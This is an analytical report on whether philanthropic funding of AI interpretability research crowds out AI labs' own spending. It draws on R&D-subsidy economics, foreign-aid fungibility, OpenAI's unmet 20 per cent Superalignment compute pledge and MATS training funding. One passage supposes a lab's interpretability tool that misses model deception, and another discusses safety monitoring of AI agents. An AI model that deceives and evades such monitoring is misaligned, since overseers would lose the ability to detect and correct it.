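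If outside research piles up and only people with the right experience can use it, a lab has more reason to employ such people. The numerical model can include this. Let L be the number of units the lab does, and let m measure how much each outside unit raises the return on internal work. Suppose the return on the lab's next unit, relative to its cost, is

(100 + mT)/(L + kT).

The lab stops when this reaches 1, so it does 100 + (m − k)T units. If k is 0.25 and m is 0.5, 20 outside units replace 5 of the lab's own but make another 10 worthwhile, so the lab does 105 units, 5 more than it would without the grant. If m and k are equal, the two effects cancel and the lab's budget stays the same, even though the outside research has changed what the lab can do.

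Cohen and Levinthal predicted that more outside knowledge would lead firms to do more R&D when that knowledge was hard to learn. Knowledge is harder to learn when it is complex, builds heavily on earlier findings, or isn't clearly written down. A fast-moving field also takes more staff to follow. They thought firms would need more internal expertise to use basic university research than to use work from suppliers or contract researchers, who target the firm's needs. If anyone can use the knowledge without special training, this reason for doing more R&D disappears.

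For interpretability, this suggests that a grant for basic science is more likely to crowd in lab spending than a grant for a finished tool. An engineer can run a well-documented program without knowing the theory behind it, so the lab may use it and cancel its own version. A lab can't use a new account of how networks store facts until someone there understands it well enough to try it on the lab's models.

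Research that is harder to absorb raises the return on a firm's own R&D, but only up to a point. Cohen and Levinthal's formal model implied that the return always rises with difficulty. Leahy and Neary found this implausible at the extreme, since a firm gains nothing by preparing to absorb research it could never use. In one special case they consider, with two equal firms, the extra return peaks when outside research is exactly halfway between effortless and impossible to absorb.

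The lab also needs some expertise to respond to outside research. Cohen and Levinthal pointed out that a firm must already know something about a field to judge whether learning more is worthwhile. A company with no interpretability researchers may therefore ignore outside results and neither cut nor increase its spending.

Competition between labs complicates the prediction, because a lab has less reason to do research if its rivals will learn from it at the lab's expense. According to Cohen and Levinthal, the chance to learn from rivals gives a firm a reason to do more research, and this effect may even be the stronger one if one firm's advances do little damage to another's profits. Frontier labs compete closely, so that condition probably doesn't hold for them. But Leahy and Neary found that knowledge from outside the industry makes the rivals' gain smaller relative to the firm's own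 return, which weakens the reason to hold back. University research might therefore encourage labs to do more of their own, even when they would rather not help each other.

All this theory is about companies in general. *Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989) reports regressions in which the ease of learning did affect how R&D spending responded to outside knowledge, but it does not cover philanthropic grants.

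### How well the assumptions fit interpretability

Published interpretability research resembles a public good because anyone can use it for free, but labs can keep their own work private. One grant can therefore reduce spending at several labs that use the same outside result. Suppose three labs each want 100 units of research, keep their own work private and regard outside work as a perfect substitute. A grant that produces 20 published units lets each lab cut 20, for a total of 60. Even if each lab cuts only a quarter of a unit for every published unit (k = 0.25), the three together cut 15.

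Much of what they cut would have been duplicated work, so the world loses less knowledge than it would if the labs' research didn't overlap. The freed money is still three times the grant in the first case and three quarters of it in the second. If the labs had shared everything, each could have relied partly on the others' research, and their combined cut would have been close to 20. A funder who considers only what one lab would have done can therefore badly underestimate how much money a grant frees.

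Outside researchers have limited access to the internals of frontier models, which keeps k low for research that depends on them. A lab can raise k by giving an outside team access. Suppose the team's work has a k of 0.25 when it studies an open-weight model and 0.8 when it studies the lab's own. For the same 20 units of philanthropic money, the lab's cut rises from 5 to 16, because access makes the research more useful to the lab and so replaces more of what the lab would have done itself.

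The foundation may still prefer the version with access. If the freed money does neither good nor harm, access is worthwhile when it makes each of the 20 outside units more valuable to the foundation by over 0.55 of a lab unit, since the total gain then exceeds the 11 extra units the lab cuts. Studying a frontier model could well add that much value if the results don't carry over from smaller models. Access probably adds less than that for basic questions that a small open-weight model can answer.

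The theory also assumes that contributors know what others are giving. A lab may never hear about a $200,000 grant to a university group, and if it doesn't know about the grant or use the results, it won't respond. It is more likely to notice a resulting paper or tool than the grant itself, perhaps after its own researchers have finished something similar. But limited information doesn't guarantee low displacement. Barbieri and Malueg show that when contributors have private information, crowding out can be less than one for one, exactly one for one, or more.

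A small grant can displace lab spending even though labs hire whole people. Suppose outside results save a lab a fifth of one researcher's work. Usually the lab will hire as many people as before, but there may be a one-in-five chance that the results lead it to hire one fewer, so the expected cut is still a fifth of a researcher. The size of the grant therefore matters mainly because a lab is more likely to overlook a small one.

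A lab is more likely to notice a hundred small grants than one. Together they might support enough outside researchers that the lab's managers decide they can leave basic science to universities. A foundation that checked each grant separately might find no displacement, even though its programme as a whole had changed what the lab was willing to pay for.

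## What happened when outside money entered other research fields?

A foundation's grant could lead a lab to cut its own spending by the full amount, keep its budget the same, or spend more. The best evidence comes from government funding of science, where economists have studied since the 1950s whether public money makes companies spend less on their own R&D. Some of that money goes to companies, and some pays for university research that companies may later use. The university funding is closer to what a foundation does when it funds interpretability outside the labs.

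### A count of 33 results

In *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, David, Hall and Toole (1999) reviewed 35 years of statistical studies. In 11 of the 33 sets of results they compared, company-funded R&D fell on balance when public money rose.

| Level of analysis | US data | Other countries | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms, laboratories and lines of business | 7 of 12 | 2 of 7 | 9 of 19 |
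| Industries and whole economies | 2 of 9 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 14 |
| All levels | 9 of 21 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 33 |

Several of the other 22 found no clear effect, and a study of Norwegian manufacturers found that a subsidy neither displaced the firms' own spending nor added to it.

Public money appears to replace company money in nearly half the studies of firms but in only one in seven studies of industries or whole economies. David and colleagues expected such a gap. When a technology becomes promising, governments and companies both put more money into it, so their spending rises together even if neither affects the other. Public money can also push up researchers' wages, in which case companies spend more without getting more research. Both effects can hide crowding out in the totals. But the industry studies may also capture a real effect that the firm studies miss, because research at one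 firm can make research at another more worthwhile.

Much of the American evidence concerns government contracts, many of them for defence and aerospace. A company hoping to sell to the government might have funded the research anyway in order to bid, so a contract can easily replace the company's own money. Companies that don't win a contract may give up on the technology because the winner has a head start. These reasons for crowding out are weaker for university grants, which don't include a promise to buy anything.

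David and colleagues called the findings ambivalent. They complained mainly that researchers rarely specified the experiment they had in mind, including which policy would change and what evidence would show that public and private money were substitutes. The studies also covered different periods, industries and kinds of subsidy. David and colleagues therefore declined to combine them into one estimate, and warned that simply counting the results for and against could not be very informative.

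### When the company itself gets the grant

The starkest case of displacement comes from the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which US federal agencies fund research at small firms. Firms that do more research win more of these grants, so simply comparing winners with other firms would overstate how much the grants stimulate research. Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, used a multi-equation model to separate the effect of research on winning grants from the effect of grants on research.

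The grants had no effect on employment. For each dollar a firm won, it spent a dollar less of its own money on R&D, so its total research budget stayed the same. The sample was small, though. The earlier version of the study, which David and colleagues reviewed, compared 81 firms' R&D spending in 1992, controlling for their 1990 spending, their size and whether they had ever applied for a grant.

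An article from the Cato Institute argued that programmes of this kind can look successful while paying for projects that need no subsidy. David and colleagues explained that officials under pressure to show a high success rate tend to choose projects with good commercial prospects, which are the ones companies are most willing to fund themselves. A foundation choosing among interpretability start-ups is also tempted to pick those with good commercial prospects.

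Other evidence on the same programme is more encouraging. The economist Sabrina Howell found that winning a grant doubled a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital, according to ITIF (2020), a think tank that argues for more federal R&D. This is compatible with Wallsten's result, because a firm could replace its own money with the grant and still find investors more easily afterwards. The finding does not by itself show crowding in, because if investors have a fixed amount to spend, the money they put into the winner comes out of some other start-up.

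A good way to study such grants is to compare firms that barely won with firms that barely lost, since the two groups should be similar. Clancy's *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D* describes several papers that do this. In one, a grant of €1.6 million produced about €2 million in value for the winning firm within a few years, based on a conservative valuation of its patents. Another paper found that benefits to other firms raised the total value two to four times. These estimates measure the research's value, so they don't show whether the winners cut their own spending.

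Studies published since about 2000 have mostly reached a different conclusion from Wallsten's. Becker surveyed them in *Public R&D Policies and Private R&D Investment* and concluded that subsidies typically stimulate private R&D, whereas earlier work had often found crowding out. More of the recent studies compare subsidised firms with unsubsidised ones to estimate what firms would have spent without the subsidy. The size of the subsidy may also matter. One study of several rich countries found that subsidies stimulated private spending more as they grew, up to a point, but that very large ones could reduce it.

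The evidence on grants paid directly to companies ranges from full displacement to crowding in, where companies spend more of their own money. The average effect may be favourable, but we can infer little from it about a particular start-up that already has the money and the motive to do the work.

### When the money goes to universities

A company lab doesn't receive the grants that go to university groups, so it can't simply substitute that money for its own. It can only respond to what those groups produce. David and colleagues found only two studies of how manufacturers respond to publicly funded research at non-profit organisations.

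Toole tracked public research and American drug companies' own research across seven areas of medicine for fifteen years, which let him control for lasting differences between the areas. When the stock of public basic research in an area rose by 10 per cent, the companies' R&D investment there rose by about 5 per cent, but only after six to eight years.

Adams surveyed 208 industrial laboratories in the chemical, machinery, transport and electrical industries. More federally funded academic research led the laboratories to spend more on learning about academic research, but not on learning about industrial research. This fits the idea of absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to understand and use outside research.

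### Papers, people and patents

A university grant can produce papers that anyone can read, trained researchers whom companies can hire, and inventions that companies can license or start-ups can sell. In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) estimated how companies respond to each, using data on 3,372 publicly traded American companies from 1986 to 2015.

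They first had to work out which public science was relevant to which company. They gave more weight to papers in scientific fields where the company had recently published, and to university patents in technology classes where it had recently patented. For PhD graduates, they used an algorithm to compare dissertation abstracts with the abstracts of the company's patents. For example, it matched a 2000 MIT dissertation on the wiring of computer chips to the semiconductor company Lattice, which hired the dissertation's author in 2001.

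Cause and effect was harder to establish, because a promising technology attracts both universities and companies. Arora and colleagues therefore used differences in federal research budgets linked to the political makeup of the congressional subcommittees that draft agencies' spending plans. Research budgets tend to be smaller when the majority party holds a larger share of a subcommittee's seats, and larger when more of its members are Democrats. Neither should have much to do with which technologies are promising.

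The researchers used the make-up of the subcommittees to predict each agency's research budget. They then calculated each company's exposure to the predicted changes from the fields it worked in and the agencies that funded those fields. This let them compare companies whose exposure to public science differed for political reasons, while controlling for permanent differences between companies and for changes that affected all companies in a given year.

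The correction reversed one of the results. Without it, a 10 per cent rise in relevant university patents was associated with about 0.2 per cent more company patents. With it, the same rise reduced company patents by 1.4 per cent, or by 2.6 per cent after also controlling for papers and PhD graduates. Some of the older studies that found public and private research growing together may have had the same problem.

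The table converts their main estimates into the approximate effect of a 10 per cent rise in each kind of public science, holding the other two constant.

| Company outcome | 10% more university patents | 10% more PhD graduates | 10% more published papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | −2.6% | +3.4% | +0.2% |
| Scientific papers | −1.6% | +1.4% | −0.1% |
| Eminent scientists employed | −0.3% | +0.5% | +0.2% |
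| R&D spending | −2.0% | +2.3% | +0.1% |

In the papers column, only the tiny effect on eminent scientists is statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence that university patents reduced R&D spending is borderline. If they had no effect, there would be about a 7 per cent chance of an estimate at least that far from zero. The evidence for the falls in company patents and papers is much stronger.

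The effects look larger when Arora and colleagues state them per standard deviation, a common measure of how widely a quantity varies. They report that an increase of one standard deviation in relevant university patents reduces company patents by 51 per cent and R&D spending by 38 per cent. But that increase is very large, nearly twice the average stock of relevant university patents. PhD graduates have effects of similar size in the other direction, raising company patents by 53 per cent and R&D spending by 33 per cent.

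University patents could make a company do less research in two ways. The company might license them as a cheap replacement for its own inventions, or start-ups might use them to compete with it, making its inventions less profitable. Cheap replacements should raise the company's market value, and competition should lower it. Arora and colleagues found that market value fell relative to assets, so competition appears to be the stronger effect.

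The result for papers matters most for interpretability, because most grants in the field mainly produce papers. Companies hardly responded to papers on average. Arora and colleagues think most firms can't do much with an abstract idea until somebody turns it into an invention or they hire somebody who understands it. Another explanation comes from Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi, who found that companies gain little on average from using public science, especially in crowded fields where rivals can use it too. The gains are larger for the first company to use a finding, and companies that do their own research are more likely to be first. A lab that wants to be first therefore has a reason to keep its interpretability researchers even if universities publish more.

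*Management Science* has accepted a later version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, which describes the result for papers more cautiously. It reports "little direct contemporaneous response" on average, with more sign of crowding in among life-science companies and companies near the technological frontier. Companies could still respond later, as the drug companies in Toole's study did after six to eight years. The 2023 version also counts older papers, giving them less weight as they age, so it should capture part of any delayed effect but could miss some.

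### Leading companies and drug companies

Frontier labs are unusual companies, so an average across thousands of firms may not describe them well. Arora and colleagues also looked separately at companies with the most novel patents (the top tenth in a given year). A 10 per cent rise in university patents reduced other companies' patents by about 2.2 per cent, but the effect on these leaders was close to zero. The leaders also responded more strongly to a larger supply of PhD graduates.

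Part of this contrast may be an artefact of how leaders are defined. A company counts as a leader in any year when it has unusually many novel patents, so it will naturally have a lot of patents that year. Scientific papers are a better test because they aren't part of the definition. A 10 per cent rise in university patents reduced the leaders' papers by about 0.6 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent for the rest. Leading companies still cut some of their research, but they seem to cut less than others do.

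Arora and colleagues suggest that leading firms have trouble finding outside inventions that meet their needs. AI labs may have the same trouble with tools built for small open-weight models.

University patents reduced company patenting in most industries, including software. The exception was the life sciences, where public research seemed to encourage company research. Azoulay and colleagues (2019) had found something similar for grants from the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. Arora and colleagues report that, in that study, an extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.3 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies, and that more than half the patents resulting from the grants concerned diseases other than the ones originally funded. According to Clancy, Azoulay's team estimated that each extra dollar of public money led to $2 to $3 in sales of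 new drugs.

More patents and sales don't prove that companies spent more of their own money, although somebody must have paid the high cost of developing the drugs. Drug companies are also unusually well placed to benefit from university research because a drug patent can be worth a great deal, while an AI lab can rarely charge for a better understanding of how its model works. Arora and colleagues warn against generalising from the life sciences to other industries.

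Across all industries, they estimate that growth in university patents and PhD graduates reduced company patents by an average of 1.5 per cent a year between 1986 and 2015. By the end of the period, this adds up to about 12 fewer patents a year for a company that averaged 28, though they call the net effect relatively small.

### From other fields to interpretability

Interpretability resembles these settings in several ways. Outside researchers publish most of their results and train people whom labs want to hire, and the labs are technological leaders that also do their own research. Much of the outside work is basic research, which according to Clancy makes up about a third of the US government's R&D but only 7 per cent of the private sector's.

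*Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) analysed 800,000 company publications and the patents that cited them. Companies produced more research when they used it in their own inventions and less when their rivals used it. AI labs face the same conflict, since they can use their own research but rivals can use it too. A lab that applies interpretability to its own models therefore has a reason to continue its research regardless of what universities do.

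Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, found that large companies near the technological frontier were especially likely to invest in sciences where American universities lagged behind. If labs built interpretability teams partly because universities had little to offer, philanthropy that strengthens university research could weaken that motive in the long run.

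The most serious difference is that the studies of company spending measure total R&D, while the displacement rate is about particular projects. If a lab cancelled an interpretability project because a university group was doing it, and spent the money on training a larger model, these studies would show no crowding out. Toole partly deals with this problem by separating drug research into seven areas, but most of the other studies don't.

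Patents are an imperfect stand-in for interpretability tools. University groups often release their code for free, and a start-up that builds on that code may sell to a lab without competing with the lab's chatbot. The loss of business that discouraged companies in the patent data would then be smaller. The lab could still use the free tool in place of its own, so some substitution would remain.

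Displacement is harder to see when it happens gradually. Becker notes that wages for highly qualified scientists and engineers make up at least half of a typical R&D budget, and that companies avoid sudden cuts because experienced people are expensive to replace. After a university publishes a good paper, a lab is therefore more likely to hire fewer interpretability researchers over the next few years than to dismiss its team, and a growing budget would hide the change. Another limitation is that the data from Arora and colleagues end in 2015, before large language models became commercial products.

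Another kind of displacement wouldn't show up in how a lab responds to published results. A university group that wins a grant may stop asking companies for money. Suppose it would otherwise have applied to four companies, each with a 10 per cent chance of giving it $300,000, for an expected total of $120,000. If a foundation gives it $600,000 and it drops the applications, the displacement rate is 0.2, even though no company has changed its policy. The companies may never know that they would have funded the group. But if they have set aside a fixed sum for academic interpretability, they may give the money to another group, which would keep it in the field.

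### What displacement rates are plausible?

The estimates in the table are percentages, and a displacement rate is a matter of dollars. The conversion depends on how much labs spend compared with outsiders. Let C be what all the labs together spend each year on interpretability and P what outsiders spend, and let e be the percentage change in lab spending when outside work grows by 1 per cent. An extra dollar from outside then displaces

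d = −e × C/P

dollars of lab money. Suppose labs respond to an outside tool as companies responded to university patents, so that e is about −0.2. If labs and outsiders spend the same amount, d is 0.2. If labs spend four times as much, d is 0.8. A small percentage cut in a large budget can therefore cancel most of a small grant. This assumes that outside spending rises permanently, that the output of outside research grows in proportion to it, and that interpretability budgets respond in the same way as total R&D did.

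For papers, the best estimate of e is 0.014, which implies very slight crowding in. The margin of error runs from about −0.05 to 0.07. At the pessimistic end, −0.05, d would be 0.2 if labs spent four times as much as outsiders and 0.4 if they spent eight times as much.

The ranges below are judgements based on these figures, adjusted for the differences between the settings. None of the studies estimated these ranges for interpretability.

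| Kind of grant | Closest evidence | Plausible displacement rate |
|---|---|---|
| University research that leads mainly to papers | Arora and colleagues on papers, Toole on drug research | 0 to 0.5, possibly below 0 |
| A finished tool that labs can use | Arora and colleagues on university patents | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| A start-up's own project | Wallsten, Becker | 0 to 1, possibly below 0 |

The top of the first range is higher than the estimate for papers alone would suggest, because labs may move money between projects without changing their total R&D, and grantees may stop approaching companies. Rates below 0 are included because outside money may lead companies to spend more (crowding in), as public research seems to have done in medicine.

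The range for start-ups is wide because the studies disagree and because much depends on the firm. A start-up that has just raised $150 million for the same project could use the grant in place of its investors' money. One that investors have repeatedly turned down is more likely to need the grant, although the investors may have had good reasons for declining.

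## If a lab saves money on interpretability, does it spend it on capabilities?

Displacement is a more serious problem if a lab uses the money it saves to make its models more powerful. The worry rests on four premises:

1. The grant leads the lab to spend less of its own money on interpretability.
2. The saving leaves the lab's safety budget.
3. The lab spends the saving on capabilities work.
4. The extra capabilities work does harm.

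Each of these can be partly true. A lab might cut its interpretability spending by half the value of a grant, leave some of the saving with its safety researchers and spend some of the rest on sales staff. Only the remainder would go to capabilities. The displacement rate measures the cut in interpretability spending, but it doesn't show where the money goes next. Outsiders can't follow a saving through a lab's internal accounts, but economists have done something similar with governments.

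### What governments do with earmarked aid

Donors who pay for schools in poor countries have long worried that their money frees the government to buy weapons. *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998) tested this with data on 14 developing countries from 1971 to 1990. It compared each government's spending in a sector, such as energy, with the cheap loans the government received for that sector. If governments couldn't divert the money, an extra dollar of loans would raise spending in the sector by a dollar.

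In transport and communication, spending rose by 92 cents. In energy it rose by only 36 cents, and in agriculture it didn't rise. Feyzioglu and colleagues concluded that governments diverted education loans too, but that result depends on which spending data they used. They suggested that transport might be different because donors often required the government to pay part of the cost, and because transport projects come in such large pieces that a government can't easily trim its own share. Interpretability spending is easier to trim, since a lab can run fewer experiments.

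The flypaper effect is economists' term for the tendency of earmarked money to stay where it is given. In the 14 countries, each dollar of aid raised total government spending by about 95 cents, so governments spent nearly all of it, though not always on the intended sector. In a larger sample of 38 countries, total spending rose by only 33 cents per dollar, and governments used the rest to lower taxes. A lab that saves money on interpretability could likewise spend it on teams other than safety.

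Feyzioglu and colleagues found no evidence that governments diverted aid to the military, but this is less reassuring for AI than it looks. When these governments spent an extra dollar of their own, only about 11 cents went to defence. Even if they had treated every aid dollar as ordinary revenue, little would have reached the military, and a small sample might not have revealed it. Capabilities work presumably takes a far larger share of a frontier lab's extra dollar, so money that joins the lab's general funds is much more likely to be spent on capabilities.

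Later work suggests that some of these studies exaggerated how much governments divert. *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?* separates aid that passes through a government's budget from aid that doesn't. If a donor pays foreign experts directly, the money never appears in the government's accounts, and a researcher who expects to find it there will wrongly conclude that the government has cut its own spending. With the two kinds of aid separated, technical cooperation, which is mostly off-budget, displaced little government spending on health or education. A foundation's grant to a university group also bypasses the lab's budget, so off-budget aid may be the closer comparison.

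The results also vary by place. *What Does Aid to Africa Finance?* (Devarajan, Rajkumar and Swaroop, 1998) found that aid to sub-Saharan Africa may be partially fungible. Earlier studies of single countries had found substantial diversion in the Dominican Republic and none in Indonesia. Labs probably differ as much as governments do, and the aid data can't show which labs would divert a saving.

### Cash, computing time and researchers

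Cash is the easiest resource for a lab to move, but cash may not limit its capabilities work. A lab that can raise as much as it wants from investors should already be paying for every capabilities project it considers worthwhile. If it saves $2 million on interpretability, it may raise $2 million less. A lab that struggles to raise money is more likely to spend the saving on whatever it had to postpone.

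A lab can't get much more computing time at short notice, but if its interpretability team runs fewer experiments this month, another team can use the same chips immediately. Saved computing time is therefore more likely to go to capabilities work than saved cash of equal value. A grant for a finished tool probably saves the lab more computing time than a grant for basic science.

Experienced researchers are scarce too, but they can refuse to move to capabilities work. Someone who joined a lab to make AI safer may quit if managers ask them to make it more powerful. According to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person) had left by August 2024. A lab that no longer needs an interpretability researcher might therefore lose that person. Leaving a vacancy unfilled and hiring an engineer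 for another team would be easier.

AI systems may make it easier for a lab to shift resources between kinds of research. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work inside Anthropic at any given time. If computing time can increasingly do the work of researchers, a lab has more ways to use savings from one kind of research to advance another.

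### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

Because donors can't easily monitor what a single project adds, Feyzioglu and colleagues suggested linking aid to the government's overall spending programme. A lab could offer a similar assurance by reserving a share of its resources for safety. OpenAI offered one in July 2023, when it set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

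OpenAI never gave the team close to the promised fifth of its computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) bases this on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who spoke anonymously. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between quarterly reviews of computing budgets, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. In May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned, OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members.

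Part of the trouble was that nobody had defined the promise. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20 per cent each year for four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the final year. The promise also covered only computing power "secured to date", so it would be a shrinking share of the lab's capacity as that capacity grew. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing time a year when it made the promise, and its capacity then doubled annually. The promised 20 units, spread evenly over four years, would be 5 per cent of capacity in the first year and about 0.6 per cent in the fourth.

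In a 2026 New Yorker article, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it got between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's computing power. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The team's researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, described the promise as "a pretty effective retention tool".

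OpenAI maintains that it kept its word. In a 2024 letter, it told US senators that it would continue to uphold the commitment (BNN Bloomberg, 2024) and that it had always intended the 20 per cent for safety work across the company. OpenAI wrote in the original announcement that it expected "many teams to contribute", which gives the second claim some support. But a company that decides for itself what counts as safety work can meet almost any target, for instance by counting the tests it runs on every product before release.

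This case shows how easily a safety team can lose resources, though it was not displacement because no foundation was involved. Under quarterly budgeting, if a team needed less computing time, managers could give its allocation to someone else within a few months. Kahn's sources thought that without Sutskever, nobody on the safety team had enough influence to secure its share.

The same facts also give a reason to expect a saving to stay in interpretability. The shortage had held up the team's more ambitious ideas, so if outside researchers had taken over one of its projects, the team would have had plenty of other uses for the capacity. Managers who were already giving it so little might not have bothered to take any back. And if the chips really were OpenAI's worst, they would have been of limited use for training a frontier model.

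Anthropic's figures are also hard to interpret. According to Scripps News, the company says it dedicates 6 to 12 per cent of its computing resources to safety monitoring, depending on the task. Monitoring means watching AI systems while they work, which is different from studying how they work. A lab has to do more monitoring as it runs more agents, so its spending on monitoring could rise while its spending on interpretability fell.

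### A $10 million grant

People disagree about how much harm a saving does if it reaches capabilities work. The main argument for harm is that faster progress on capabilities leaves less time for safety research. Some of the people who run labs seem to accept part of this. Scripps News reported that Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all voiced support for slowing frontier development, even as they continued to build frontier systems. But some capabilities spending, such as making a chatbot faster, may not bring dangerous systems any closer, and spending that helps a careful lab stay ahead of a careless one might even do good.

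Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to a university group, and the displacement rate is 0.4. The grant adds $6 million of interpretability work and frees $4 million at a lab. The lab leaves $1 million of this with its safety team, whose other research is worth 80% as much per dollar as interpretability. It spends $1 million on offices and sales, which do neither good nor harm, and $2 million on capabilities. Half of the freed money, or a fifth of the grant, therefore goes to capabilities.

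Let h be the harm from a dollar of capabilities work, relative to the good from a dollar of interpretability work. The net value of the grant, in millions of dollars of interpretability work, is then

6 + 0.8 − 2h.

| Harm per capabilities dollar (h) | Net value of the grant |
|---|---|
| 0 | $6.8 million |
| 0.1 | $6.6 million |
| 1 | $4.8 million |
| 3.4 | $0 |
| 10 | −$13.2 million |

The grant does more harm than good only if h exceeds 3.4. But if the foundation's next best grant would do 60 cents of good per dollar, it would do $6 million of good with the same $10 million, so the interpretability grant is the better choice only if h is below 0.4.

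A funder has to compare the $2 million of added capabilities spending with the $6 million of research dollar for dollar, even though the effects of both are small. If the lab spends $10 billion a year on capabilities, the grant has raised that by only 0.02 per cent. But $6 million of research is also unlikely to make the difference between safe and dangerous AI. A funder who ignores a tiny chance of harm should also ignore a tiny chance of good, and would then have no reason to make the grant.

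The size of the lab's budget does matter in another way, because an extra dollar probably achieves less where a lab already spends $10 billion than it would in a small field. Suppose the world spends $100 million a year on interpretability, and that a 1 per cent rise in capabilities spending does as much harm as a 1 per cent rise in interpretability spending does good. The first rise costs $100 million and the second costs $1 million, so h is 0.01. For h to reach 3.4, the rise in capabilities spending would have to do 340 times as much harm as the rise in interpretability spending does good. Someone could still believe that, most plausibly because they think interpretability does almost no good, but then the grant would be a poor idea even without displacement.

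### When the research itself makes models stronger

A grant can also speed up capabilities work without freeing any money, because labs can use the results. This knowledge effect shrinks as displacement rises, while the budget effect grows. If a lab would have published the same study anyway, the grant gives capabilities researchers nothing new. If nobody else would have funded the study, the grant frees no money, but every lab can learn something it otherwise wouldn't.

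In the $10 million example, if each dollar of interpretability work does 30 cents' worth of harm by helping labs build stronger models, the $6 million of additional work is worth only $4.2 million. With h at 1, the net value of the grant then falls from $4.8 million to $3 million. This $1.8 million loss from the knowledge effect is nearly as large as the $2 million of harm from the money that reached capabilities.

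Researchers dispute whether interpretability has ever helped in this way. Those who think it has can cite the Hyena paper and also steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal signals while it runs. Sceptics reply that steering based on interpretability isn't obviously better than other ways of steering. They also doubt that interpretability has much influenced how engineers think, because the most useful intuitions about building models seem to have come from elsewhere.

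The shortage of clear examples supports the sceptics only weakly, because a lab that had used interpretability to train a better model would have a commercial reason to keep quiet about it.

More people agree that interpretability could help capabilities in future. But trying to understand networks in detail has historically been a poor way to improve them, so interpretability could help capabilities and still help less than the same effort spent on capabilities directly.

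The risk also differs between projects. A method that makes training cheaper helps capabilities whatever its inventors intended. Work that gives people more control over a model is more plausibly safety research, although a model that does what people want is also a better product.

Some strong supporters of interpretability think researchers should eventually stop publishing results that could significantly advance capabilities, and share them only with people at other organisations who have promised not to use them to build more powerful models. They accept that secrecy would slow research, and some think the field should keep growing in the open for now because it is still far from dangerous results. But they expect a dilemma later, because interpretability research would probably produce serious capabilities advances before it became good enough to make AI much safer.

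If a foundation kept its results secret, it would give up the public benefit that can make a grant worthwhile even when it fully displaces company money. A foundation can largely avoid this conflict by funding an independent test of a lab's interpretability tool. The lab was unlikely to pay for the test, so the grant frees little of the lab's money, and learning that the tool misses deception does little to help other labs build a stronger model.

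## Do grants for training researchers subsidise company hiring?

A foundation can pay to train interpretability researchers whom an AI company then hires. If the company would otherwise have paid for the training itself, the grant has saved money for one of the best-funded companies in the world. But a larger supply of trained people can also lead companies to do more research. In the American data on public science, an increase in PhD graduates had this effect.

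### Who pays for MATS and ARENA

MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is the largest training programme in AI safety. It pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London. Its co-director, Ryan Kidd, said in Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that interpretability made up about 26 per cent of the current programme. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, each fellow receives a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. The mentors include staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

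Coefficient Giving pays for nearly all of this. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research*, a third-party record of grants, lists $23,648,000 over two years from May 2025. The wiki marks the entry as having failed a source check, but MATS's *Financial Transparency* supports it, showing a payment of $11,823,980 from Coefficient Giving in July 2025, $20 less than half the total. Coefficient Giving and its main backer, Good Ventures, supplied about 96 per cent of the $20.9 million in cash donations that MATS lists for 2025.

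The labs that recruit from MATS don't appear among its cash donors. They have given computing credits and model access, which MATS values at $35,000 from Anthropic in 2024, $100,000 from Google in 2025 and $120,000 from OpenAI in 2026. They also let their staff act as mentors, which may be worth much more.

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a smaller programme, teaches the machine-learning engineering needed for technical safety jobs. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* lists a Coefficient Giving grant of £845,790 (about $1.04 million) from January 2025.

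Both grants come from Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which gave more than $150 million in 2025. Asya, a member of the team, explains the reasoning in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*: someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on an important problem almost doubles their own lifetime impact. This is true only if the friend would otherwise have done something less useful.

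### Where the trainees go

MATS reports that 80 per cent of the alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent have co-founded AI safety start-ups. The 80 per cent figure includes alumni at non-profits and government institutes as well as those on labs' safety teams, so it doesn't show how many the labs hired.

There seems to be no reliable public breakdown by employer. An unsigned analysis of a 2025 MATS alumni survey lists 50 to 100 per cent of each cohort under "frontier lab", but doesn't define the term. It also lists 83 to 100 per cent of the same cohorts under AI safety organisations. Few people work for both at once, so the "frontier lab" figures probably count something other than current employers. The survey was voluntary, and successful alumni were more likely to answer.

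A separate count covered 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships in AI safety and governance, about a third of them from MATS. Its author roughly estimated that 4.5 per cent, or about 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. The estimate excludes the labs' safety staff, who are the most relevant group for this question.

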